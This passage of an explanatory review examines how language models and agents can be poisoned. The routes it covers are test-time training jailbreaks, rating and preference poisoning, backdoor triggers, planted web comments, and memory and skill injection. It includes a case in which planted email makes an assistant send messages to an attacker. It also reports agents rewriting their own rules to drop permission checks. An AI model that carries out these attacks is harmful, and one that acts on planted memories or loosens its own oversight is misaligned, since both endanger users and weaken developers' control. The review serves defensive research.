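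Some systems infer rewards from what users do after the model answers. Attackers can influence these rewards through their own behaviour, and sometimes through the files or test results that the system treats as signs of success. Under the simplified reward for Cursor's Tab model, accepting a bad suggestion instead of rejecting it raises its reward from −0.25 to 0.75. But outsiders usually don't know the reward formula, and the developer can change it at any time.

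Steering a learner with false rewards sometimes takes a lot of tampering. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies simplified decision problems in which rewards depend linearly on features of each situation and action. It gives a mathematical test for whether an attacker can steer a learner to a chosen behaviour with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. In some problems this is impossible, because actions share features and the attacker can't make the alternatives look worse without changing the reward for the chosen behaviour. The tampering needed then grows in proportion to the length of training. The paper's main attacker knows the whole problem and can rewrite any reward, so a real user would probably find the attack harder. But the proof doesn't cover language models.

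The remaining route is to get the model to change its weights while it processes an input. The attacker controls that input and sees the result immediately, without waiting for a model release.

### Attacks on test-time training

*Test-time training* means changing a model's weights while it is in use, based on the inputs it is handling. A typical system takes a few training steps on a prompt, answers it, and then discards the changes. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) say that researchers had studied attacks on such systems extensively in computer vision but had largely left the threat to language model safety unexplored. Only three studies of attacks on language models that use test-time training seem to have appeared since the start of 2025, all in 2026. They mostly concern *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to comply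 with a request that its developer trained it to refuse.

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid et al., March 2026) tested a method for improving mathematical reasoning without an answer key. The model writes 64 answers to each problem, and training rewards the ones that match the most common answer. The researchers mixed jailbreak prompts into the maths problems and trained five small models on the mixture.

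This usually made the models safer. If a model refused most of the jailbreaks, refusal was the most common answer and earned the reward. On one set of jailbreaks, the smallest model's rate of harmful answers fell from 41% to 3%. But another model already complied with 82% of a different set, and training raised this to 94%. Putting a harmful request and a maths problem in the same prompt had stronger harmful effects. In every case the jailbreak prompts also left the models worse at maths than they would otherwise have been, and one model's accuracy fell from 14% to zero. Attackers who control the prompts but not the reward may therefore find it easier to make a model less useful than to make it do something specific.

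Antonelli and colleagues got much higher success rates in May, partly because they gave the attacker more control. They tried each harmful request ten times and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer was harmful. With no training, this happened for 4% of requests on average. Training an adapter on the harmful request alone raised the average to 17%, although the rate for the largest models barely changed.

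The average reached 95% when the attacker could supply five other harmful requests, each paired with the opening words of a compliant answer. Llama 3 70B went from 4% to 10% after one training step and to 94% after five. A similar attack on a 120-billion-parameter model, through a commercial fine-tuning service, succeeded on every request after ten steps and cost less than two dollars. In these versions the attacker writes part of the target answer, so they are closer to fine-tuning a private copy than to weights injection.

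Repeated training on a few examples can also make a model produce nonsense that begins with "Sure, here is". Antonelli and colleagues found that an automated judge tended to count this as harmful, inflating success rates by up to 13 percentage points. They excluded these outputs from their results.

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which came out in November, describes the attack closest to weights injection. The test system trains an adapter on each user message and keeps the adapter until the conversation ends. The attacker can only send messages. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers prepared eleven messages that began harmlessly and moved towards the request in small steps. The system answered each message and then trained on it. The twelfth message made the harmful request, and the system answered without training on it.

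Feng and colleagues then sent the same messages to the same models with training switched off. Across four models with about four to eight billion weights, training raised the success rate by an average of 13 percentage points for a single answer and 22 points for ten attempts. With ten attempts, the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20% to 51%.

These updates trained the model only to predict the user's messages and never included a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues explain the result by summing the inner products described above over the eleven updates. An update that makes a question easier to predict also tends to make a matching answer more likely.

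The researchers tested this explanation by letting the system answer the attacker's messages while training it on other text. Training on harmless messages on the same topic, harmful messages on a different topic, or ordinary instructions removed most of the effect. The attacker's success rate with ten attempts stayed within 11 points of the rate without training, whereas training on the attacker's own messages had raised it by 16 to 31 points. The text had to be both harmful and on the attacker's topic, which is roughly what the inner product predicts.

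The adapter is discarded when the conversation ends, so these attackers compromise only their own session. To harm other users this way, an outsider would need a system that shares adapters between users or later merges them into the main weights.

### How prompt injection differs

Prompt injection doesn't change *θ*, so the hostile text has to compete with the developer's instructions, the user's request and any other page in the context. A stronger instruction or a more convincing source can outweigh it. The attacker also has to get the text into the context each time. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) cites this need to intervene while the model is running as a practical limit on similar prompt-based attacks.

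Poisoned examples compete with other training examples instead, and that competition ends before the victim asks anything. The context can still affect the answer. If Carla's assistant had searched for the company and found its real website, the correct account number in the context might have overridden the false one in the weights.

Removing hostile text from the context has a drawback too. Willison (2025) quotes the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who point out that clearing a contaminated context also throws away everything useful in it.

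Feng and colleagues measured the effects of context and weight changes in one model, Qwen3-8B, by swapping conversations and adapters between sessions. With the original weights and the attacker's whole conversation in the context, the model complied with 59% of the harmful requests. With the trained adapter and no conversation, it complied with 8%, compared with 1% for the original weights. With both the adapter and the conversation, it complied with 73%. In this experiment the context increased compliance much more than the weight changes did, which isn't surprising after only eleven small training steps.

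The two effects also reinforced each other. The trained adapter changed the model's answers earlier in the conversation, and those answers stayed in the context. When the researchers gave that conversation to the model with its original weights, which had not been trained on the attacker's content, the attack's success over ten attempts rose from 67% to 80%.

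## Can an ordinary user change a model for everyone, and how many examples does it take?

In the laboratory, a few hundred ratings from one user can be enough to change how a small model answers everyone. The main evidence is an MIT experiment by Hillel and colleagues, in which the attacker could do only what an ordinary chatbot user can. The change was large when the model had to choose between two prepared answers. When asked open questions, the model rarely stated false facts, but it did write insecure code. Nobody seems to have shown such an attack working on a commercial system.

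### Two hundred bad ratings

The attacker in this experiment controls only prompts and ratings, and so uses prompts that should produce a particular falsehood about half the time. Hillel and colleagues first checked that such prompts worked. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. At those rates, an attacker would need about 300 to 470 conversations to collect 200 false answers to approve, which one person could manage.

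They then trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely, with a penalty for drifting from the old model. They cross-checked their results on Qwen2.5-7B, but the main figures are for Zephyr.

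One target was a false claim about an invented animal. When the original model had to pick the correct statement from two, it chose the false one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question that other users would ask. Another target was false but plausible financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, for which the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a routine benchmark would probably have missed the attack.

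A model guessing at random between the two options would pick the false one half the time. The 51% result therefore shows that training had stopped the model from favouring the true option, and only the 65% and 80.7% results show it favouring the false one. Hillel and colleagues attribute the high starting rate for financial news to small models' tendency to make things up when a question about markets is vague.

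The attack on computer code worked better. The attacker rewarded programs that fetch data from a website without checking the site's security certificate, a flaw that lets someone else intercept the data. After training, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of forced choices. More importantly, when the researchers simply asked for code, it wrote the flaw into 60% of its programs.

Poisoning was much less effective at getting false facts into open answers. Hillel and colleagues used training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 items and poisoned up to 40% of the items, or as many as 2,000, but the model still reverted to what it would have said before. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 items poisoned, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. An outsider is very unlikely to supply half of a large provider's ratings.

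The training method can teach facts, though. For comparison, the researchers gave the attacker direct access to the data, so that each false claim appeared as an approved answer to a plain question. When 200 of the 2,000 items were of this kind, the model gave the falsehood in 97% of forced choices and 93% of open answers. An ordinary user can't create these items, because a model that hasn't already learned the false claim won't give it in reply to a plain question. The user has to elicit it with an unusual prompt, and the model probably learns the answer partly as a response to that prompt.

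This also helps explain the result for code. The model could already write both the secure and the insecure version, so the ratings only had to change which it preferred. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is easier than getting a model to accept a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. If they are right, the more realistic danger is that false ratings will make an occasional bad behavior more frequent.

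The experiment also skipped the most uncertain part of a real attack, which is getting ratings through a live product and into the training set. Hillel and colleagues assembled records like those such a user would leave, and every poisoned item reached the training set. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

### Preferring an answer without giving it

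The attack was much weaker under DPO (direct preference optimization), a common training method that learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. With the same mixture of data, Hillel and colleagues report that the model chose the false option in 11% of forced choices and made false claims in 5% of open answers. They call this "comparable" to the result under KTO, but the KTO rates were far higher, at 51% and 65%.

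DPO's formula suggests one reason. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the loss is

−log *σ*(*β*[*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)])

Here *r* is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a setting the developer chooses. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' values of *r*, so training can reduce it by making the rejected answer rarer without making the preferred one common.

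Suppose a false answer starts with a probability of one in a million and the true answer with one in ten. If training cuts the true answer to one in ten million and leaves the false one unchanged, the false answer is now ten times as likely as the true one. The model would pick the false answer if forced to choose between the two, but it would almost always say something else in response to an open question.

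Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found that a model can learn to prefer poisoned answers yet seldom write similar ones. They trained two models with DPO on pairs of answers, 10% of which favoured an answer with a negative remark about AI. Training raised the share of those pairs in which Qwen2.5-7B gave the poisoned answer the higher probability from 1.3% to 99.6%. But on new prompts about AI, the share of its answers with negative remarks rose only from 1% to 7%. For the smaller Pythia-2.8B, that share rose from 1% to 30%. The attacker supplied both answers in each pair, so a user who could only rate answers would probably have had less effect.

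DPO can also be poisoned, so it isn't a defence. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests when a fixed phrase appeared in the prompt. They added the phrase to some prompts and swapped those prompts' preferred and rejected answers. With 1.5% of the pairs poisoned, a 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3 complied with 92.8% of harmful requests containing the phrase. With 2%, it complied with all of them.

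The results probably differ because the attackers were trying to teach different things. Sanderson and colleagues needed the model to stop refusing in response to an obvious cue, and it could already write a compliant answer. Hillel and colleagues needed their model to assert something new. Wu and colleagues' models could easily criticise AI, but the cue was a whole topic rather than one phrase, which may be harder to learn.

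Some developers first train a separate *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, and then use its scores as rewards when training the main model. Sanderson and colleagues found this harder to poison than training directly on preferences. Corrupting 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect alone, but it worked on larger models when the researchers had also poisoned an earlier stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In that stage they poisoned 2% of the examples of refusals, or 90 items in a dataset of 24,500. Even the combination did not work on the smallest model.

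That result matters for a provider that uses saved conversations as examples and users' ratings as preferences. One user could contribute to both, and tests of either source alone might suggest the risk is negligible. But Sanderson and colleagues' attacker could edit the data, which an ordinary user can't do. Developers may also be able to use training methods that tolerate some false ratings, such as those proposed in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

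### A fixed number or a fixed share?

If poisoning a model takes 1% of its training data, a provider with ten million ratings is safe from anyone who can't produce about 100,000 false ones. If it takes 200 ratings however many others there are, having more ratings doesn't protect the provider.

The best-known evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of examples is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Alexandra Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models, covering every size, received about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio, so the largest of these had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The other half were smaller models that received half or double the standard amount.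 The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Each document contained normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. They measured success by *perplexity*, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They considered a rise of 50 noticeable damage, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share needed therefore fell by a factor of more than 20 while the number of documents stayed the same.

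They found the same pattern when they continued training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-weight model, to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 items to 100,000 made little difference.

Hillel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ratings. Their model chose the false financial news 80.7% of the time with 200 poisoned items and 1,800 clean ones, and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned items and 10,000 clean ones. Halving the poison and using more than five times as much clean data therefore lowered that rate by less than eight percentage points. But one item in a hundred is roughly 6,000 times the share that worked in Souly and colleagues' largest model, so the ratings experiment tests the idea over a much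 narrower range. The 73% also comes from a forced-choice test, on which the model started at 34%.

Theoretical work on preference training seems to suggest the opposite. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add to a dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's original size.

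Yang and colleagues' own mathematics helps to reconcile the two views. They study a simplified form of DPO, where an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Flipping one preference then changes the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the weights are at the time, and that amount is never larger than 2*β*. Let *g* be the gradient of the clean data's loss at the weights the attacker wants. It measures how hard the clean data pull the model away from those weights. The flips have to cancel that pull, so

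number of flips ≥ |*g*| / 2*β*

The pull comes from all the clean pairs added together. If they all relate to the behaviour the attacker wants to change, doubling the dataset roughly doubles |*g*| and therefore the minimum number of flips. Extra pairs about something else add little to the pull and hardly change the minimum.

So both sides can be right, as in the toy example. An attacker needs a roughly fixed number of examples when the rest of the data is unrelated to the target, but needs a certain share of the examples when honest users also supply some on the same question. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment fits this explanation. They always included as many clean refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and the data they increased a hundredfold were harmless instructions.

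Hillel and colleagues' 73% may overstate the danger for the same reason. Their clean items were general feedback, and probably few of them concerned the S&P 500. A popular chatbot would have many real users asking about the index and rating the answers honestly.

Yang and colleagues also show how much an attacker gains from seeing the data. In one test on human preference data collected at Stanford, their algorithms found seven preferences out of 50 that, when reversed, moved the trained model close to a chosen target. The researchers had built the test so that a solution existed, and the attacker could inspect every pair before choosing which to reverse. An ordinary user can't see the data and would have to guess which ratings would help most.

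The variety of the examples may matter as well as their number. Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to label any text about AI as negative in tone. With 100 different poisoned texts in 10,000, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. When they instead repeated or paraphrased 50 poisoned texts to make about 200, the success rate stayed below 8%, perhaps because the texts covered too narrow a range of subjects. Posting the same thing many times may therefore be a poor way to reach the required number.

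These results don't show how many examples it would take to make a frontier model do something seriously harmful. Souly and colleagues' tests of training from scratch stop at 13 billion weights, and Hillel and colleagues' at seven billion. Writing gibberish is also simple to learn. Souly and colleagues got models to comply with harmful requests only during fine-tuning, using answers the attacker supplied. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted earlier survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples.

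Larger models might be easier to poison. Souly and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more susceptible, and they note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. These points are a reason not to assume that scale will solve the problem, but they are weak evidence about models far larger than anyone has tested.

### How much planted text reaches the training data?

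The experiments so far put poisoned examples directly into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much poisoned text would reach the training set if an attacker had to plant it on other people's websites. Computational propaganda means using automated accounts to spread a message. The attacker in this study uses such accounts to post comments under articles and blogs, hoping that a developer will later collect the pages.

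The researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for training language models, for comment sections. They replaced real comments in the archived copies with short poisoned questions and answers, without posting anything on live sites. They then processed the pages with tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. For every million pages, their figures are as follows.

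| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1,000,000 |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes basic rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall rate is about 0.13%, roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million pages and think automated commenting could reach that many.

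Most of the loss comes from pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. About 4% of the pages with comments made it through, so the attacker would need about 6,300 such pages. That assumes the sites accepted the comments and the developer's crawler later collected those pages. Many sites moderate comments or require an account, so the true number is probably higher.

A bigger problem with combining this estimate and the figure of 250 is that the comments are much shorter than the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents, and no experiment has shown that so little would be enough. The type of text also matters, because some developers use a language model to rewrite their training data. When Graf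 and colleagues tried this, it removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted opinions.

To test what the comments do to a model, they also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to two completions with the names swapped. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training tokens, the largest model's preference for the attacker's choice rose from 52.5% to 63.7%. For a model of this size, that dose is about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At the overall rate, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to place that many.

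Most of the effect then disappeared after ordinary training to follow instructions, which contained no poison. The largest model favoured the attacker's choice 53.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. This is encouraging for developers who train a model on web data and then prepare it for release. It is less reassuring for a deployed model that learns from its inputs, because it learns after that preparation and may not go through a long period of clean training afterwards.

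### Billions of tokens a day

If a provider trained its model on one billion tokens of users' activity each day, Souly and colleagues' 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up 0.042% of the day's data. One billion is modest for a large product, since Cursor has reported collecting billions of tokens for each five-hour cycle. At ten billion tokens a day, the share would be 0.0042%. Both shares are well above the 0.00016% that worked in the 13-billion-weight model. If the fixed-number result carries over to this kind of training, the volume of data offers little protection against an attack on a subject that few other users mention.

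Souly and colleagues' result may not carry over, because their models learned to imitate text that the attacker had written. This is similar to what happens when a provider trains directly on saved pages or users' messages. If the provider trains on ratings or acceptances instead, the model writes the answers, and the 200 ratings used by Hillel and colleagues are a better guide. At 500 tokens a conversation, 200 rated conversations would total 100,000 tokens, or 0.01% of the day's data. Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that this many ratings could be enough to make bad code more common, but probably not to make a model state an invented fact unprompted.

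How a provider selects its training data could matter more than how much data it has. An attacker who needs 200 poisoned items in the training set has to produce only 200 if the provider trains on every rated answer, but about 20,000 if it picks one in a hundred at random. Companies rarely publish the share they use. The nearest available estimate is the 4% survival rate for planted comments, but that describes one set of filters for web pages, which may have little in common with a filter for conversations.

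The number of training steps may also limit a sudden attack. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned documents into each batch, they needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. A provider that trains on a day's billion tokens in a few very large steps might therefore weaken the effect of 250 poisoned documents that all arrive on the same day. An attacker could spread the documents over several weeks, but there seems to be no published test of whether their effects would add up in a model that is learning from real users.

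## What happens when an AI agent stores what it has read?

A prompt injection normally ends when the context disappears, but an agent that saves what it has read can bring the hostile text back in later conversations. It might save the text as a note, as a reusable skill, or in a trace that its developer uses for training. Notes are the easiest to remove because someone can delete them. Skills are harder to remove because they can remain after the records they came from are gone. Once a developer has trained a model on a trace, the prompt injection has become a weights injection because its content has changed the weights.

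### Stored notes

Many agents have a long-term memory, usually a database or a folder of text files. After a task, the agent writes down a summary, a fact about the user, or the steps that worked. When a new request comes in, the software adds the few most similar entries to the context. In the formula *y* = *f*(*θ*, *x*), memory changes the input *x* in later conversations but not the weights *θ*. Memory poisoning, which means planting a false or hostile entry, is therefore a prompt injection that takes effect when the agent later retrieves the entry.

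Some attacks assume that the attacker can edit the agent's memory directly. AgentPoison (2024) is the usual example, as *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) points out. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a much weaker assumption. In its attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions, but all users share one memory.

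Suppose a hospital's agent looks up patient records. An attacker asks about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data are now in patient B's file. The agent looks up B and saves the exchange as an example of how to answer. Over several more questions, the attacker shortens the claim until it is gone, and the agent keeps looking up B because it copies its own saved examples. Its memory then contains a normal question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent may retrieve that example and look up B instead.

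Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a hospital-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the record the attacker wanted, and the agents answered 76.8% of the victims' later questions with the attacker's reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57% for swapping patients in one hospital database to 98.9% for swapping products in an online shop.

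In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued that MINJA's reported success rates came from idealised conditions. They give those rates as over 95% for planting records and over 70% for the attack itself. When the memory started empty, their version of the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama 3.1 8B. When it started with six genuine entries, two of them about the victim patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and zero. Llama still accepted the poisoned entries almost every time, but it followed the correct examples instead.

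This is a good criticism, although the test behind it was small. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients and two attack questions, whereas Dong and colleagues used nine pairs in each setting and 10 or 15 questions per pair. Doubling the number of attack questions to four made little difference.

Dong and colleagues' results partly support the criticism. When they raised the number of unrelated questions from other users from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one hospital database but stayed above 80% in two other settings. As with training data, genuine examples about the same subject seem to protect best.

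MINJA is also less of a threat to a personal assistant that keeps a separate memory for each user, because the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account. The other way to tamper with that memory is through something the assistant reads.

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can only publish a web page. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash or GLM-4.7-Flash read the page during a harmless task and saved what it had read, as it normally would. The researchers then gave the agent 20 unrelated tasks and counted how often it carried out the attacker's command.

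*Zombie Agents* tests attacks on two kinds of memory. The first keeps recent text and drops the oldest, so ordinary injections soon disappeared from it. The paper's injection stayed there throughout the test because it made the agent return to the attacker's page at every step, which put a fresh copy into memory each time. The second is a searchable database, where it is difficult to get the software to retrieve the hostile entry for an unrelated request. To get around this, the attacker wrapped the command in sentences on many common topics.

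The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the memory kept text word for word. When the agent first rewrote its experience as reflections or general lessons, the rate fell to between about 3% and 15%, though even 15% would be a lot for an assistant that does dozens of tasks a day. *MemPoison* (2026) also found that rewriting weakens MINJA and AgentPoison, because a summary may leave out the wording or reasoning that those attacks need, but it presents another attack designed to survive rewriting.

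*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) argues that the *Zombie Agents* attack on a database works only if the agent saves the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would stop it. The *Zombie Agents* experiment did use 300 tasks that led the agent to the hostile page, which makes it a poor guide to what a single visit would do.

Torres and colleagues' own attack, GhostWriter, seems more practical. The attacker emails someone whose assistant reads the inbox and saves what it learns. In their example, the email claims that a colleague has a new email address. The assistant saves this, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, the assistants stored the planted content about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time.

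The false bank notice in the garden company example could reach Anna in the same way, from her assistant's memory, a month after the assistant opened the page.

### Notes that go wrong without an attacker

An agent can store a dangerous memory even when its user is honest. Suppose a user in a hurry tells the agent to send one email without checking first. The agent might save this as a general preference and stop asking for confirmation.

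Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, looked for this in OpenClaw, which keeps its memory and standing instructions in text files. They used GPT-5.4 to write 70 everyday conversations of 24 turns each, in English and Chinese. They made four more versions of each conversation, each with a single hostile item added, such as a fake tool message or a bad recommendation. They ran all the conversations with four models powering the agent.

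The Harm Score rises when the agent edits its files in ways that weaken the need for permission, widen its default use of tools, or let it do more on its own. Edits to core instructions count three times as much as edits to short-term notes. The ordinary conversations scored between 3.9 and 6.7, depending on the model, and the hostile versions averaged between 4.4 and 6.4. For two of the four models, the ordinary conversations scored slightly higher than the average hostile version.

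The hostile item made little difference to the score on average, and most of the change came from the way the agent normally generalises from what users say. But the score measures what the agent wrote in its files, and a risky note doesn't always lead to a harmful action. The conversations were also artificial, although Xu and colleagues report the same problem in tests based on real users' interactions.

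When an OpenClaw agent stores a bad rule in a file, the result resembles the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, except that the agent's owner can open the file and read the rule.

### Checking what an agent saves

A defender can catch a hostile entry when the agent saves it to memory or when the software retrieves it. AM-Sentry, a defence by Torres and colleagues, can check at both points. A saving policy with three levels of strictness controls what enters the memory, and an optional screen checks each entry before it goes into the context. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced GhostWriter's success while leaving the agents useful.

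Xu and colleagues built a defence called StateGuard, in which another model compares the agent's files before and after a conversation and undoes any dangerous edits. It brought the Harm Score close to zero for all four models. It also raised many false alarms, at a rate they consider acceptable. An agent with this defence would therefore lose some harmless notes it was supposed to keep, which partly defeats the purpose of having a memory.

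Filters for hostile questions have the same trade-off. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's questions. When given an instruction written for the hospital attack, it flagged 131 of 135 questions in one hospital database but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agent. When told to flag anything risky, it flagged 53 of the shopping questions and 123 of the hospital ones, but also 34 of 50 legitimate hospital questions, which is too many for a hospital to use the filter.

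Sunil and colleagues tried giving each memory a trust score that falls as the memory ages. They found the threshold hard to set, because a strict one rejected every entry and a loose one let subtle attacks through. A more basic weakness is that checking entries one at a time can miss attacks like the one in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, which spreads its effect over several experiences that are each harmless when judged separately.

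### Reusable skills

Some agents keep notes and also work out general methods from their experience. They save these methods as *skills*, which are sets of instructions, often text files, that explain when and how to do a recurring task. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one component carries out a batch of tasks and another rewrites the skills based on what happened, without changing the model's weights.

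Generalising can do harm even when every example is correct. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents unusual problems along with solutions that worked for those problems but not for most others. A fact-checker would have approved the solutions. They also warned that something terrible would happen if the agent didn't use the method. The agents turned this into a general rule and applied it to problems it didn't suit. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 91% to 40% with GPT-4o, and from 99% to 29% with GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw.

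Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more vulnerable. Their maths results fit this, but in their medical results accuracy fell by 44 percentage points with GPT-4o and only 24 with GPT-5.4. The two models also ran in different agent software.

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to deliberately harmful records when an agent turns them into skills. The researchers, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, wrote 65 records in which a harmful action looked like part of a normal job, such as sending data to an outsider and describing it as a backup. They fed the records to two systems that extract skills, SkillX and Anything2Skill, and used DeepSeek-v4-flash for every step that needed a language model.

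A judge model flagged 98.5% of the original poisoned records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them. With Anything2Skill's main mode, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%. Anything2Skill was also more selective, producing skills from 41.5% of the disguised records and from none of another 65 that described the same kinds of action in openly malicious terms.

Extraction therefore removed much of the evidence that something was wrong, partly because skills come with tidy names and descriptions. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 37% when it saw only the instructions and 10% when it also saw the name and description. But SkillX made 264 skills from the 65 records, about four from each, and some may have contained nothing harmful. If so, the fall from 98.5% to 11.4% overstates how well extraction hid the harmful ones.

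Ying and colleagues then deleted the original records and repeated the test. Of 25 tasks chosen to set off the attack, ten led the agent to select a bad skill before the deletion and eight did afterwards, which is the basis for their claim that 80% of the attacks survive. The sample is tiny, but the result isn't surprising, because the skills are stored in a separate library that the deletion didn't touch. Putting the poisoned record straight into the context worked on 17 of the 25 tasks, but that attack stops working once the record is removed.

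The overall attack success rates, 56.2% for SkillX and 89.2% for Anything2Skill, are a poor guide to how often the attack would work on a real agent. Malicious records produced 305 of the 356 skills in the SkillX library and all 30 in the Anything2Skill library. An agent would have trouble avoiding a bad skill in such a library, and even on harmless tasks, the agent in the SkillX test chose one 20% of the time. The researchers also counted a task as a success if the detectors flagged the skill the agent selected, whether or not the agent did anything harmful. In a small follow-up, the model wrote code containing a dangerous command for three of four poisoned tasks, but the researchers never ran the code against a live service.

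The researchers also tested defences on SkillX. Reviewing skills before they entered the library blocked only 9.2% of the poisoned ones. A monitor that blocked the agent's risky actions stopped the attack on all 15 tasks tested. Using both defences together let two attacks through because, with some skills gone, the agent picked others whose actions weren't on the monitor's list. The monitor's rules also failed on Anything2Skill until the researchers rewrote them to fit its wording.

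A better approach might be to record which experiences each skill came from, as Ying and colleagues recommend. Deleting a hostile record could then trigger a review of every skill derived from it. This would be especially useful where users share skills. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) describes SkillClaw, a system that pools many users' sessions, so one person's poisoned session could affect everyone else's agent.

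### Do notes and skills count as learning?

Goedecke does not count stored notes as continuous learning, because an agent that writes to a file has not changed its weights. Security researchers tend to use broader definitions. Yang, He and colleagues define an agent's state as its weights and memory together, and call an agent self-evolving if that state changes between sessions. In their experiments, only the memory changes. Ying and colleagues mention that OWASP, which publishes well-known lists of software risks, includes memory and context poisoning in its top ten for AI agents.

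Both definitions are reasonable. An agent that stops making a mistake because of a note has learned something in the everyday sense, and it makes no difference to the victim where the false account number was stored. Stored notes are also the form of the threat that exists now, since many agents already have memories. But Goedecke's narrower definition is more useful for deciding how to respond to an attack, because the remedies are so different.

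Like poisoned weights, poisoned notes can mislead an agent repeatedly, even weeks after it read the malicious page. If several people share a memory, the notes can also harm someone whose assistant never opened that page.

On the other hand, people can read notes. An investigator can search the memory for the false account number, delete the entry, and ask the question again to see whether the answer changes. The agent can also run with its memory switched off. No method this simple works for a fact spread across billions of weights. A note also has an effect only when the software retrieves it, and even then the rest of the context can outweigh it. This is why a few genuine entries did so much to protect Sunil and colleagues' hospital agent.

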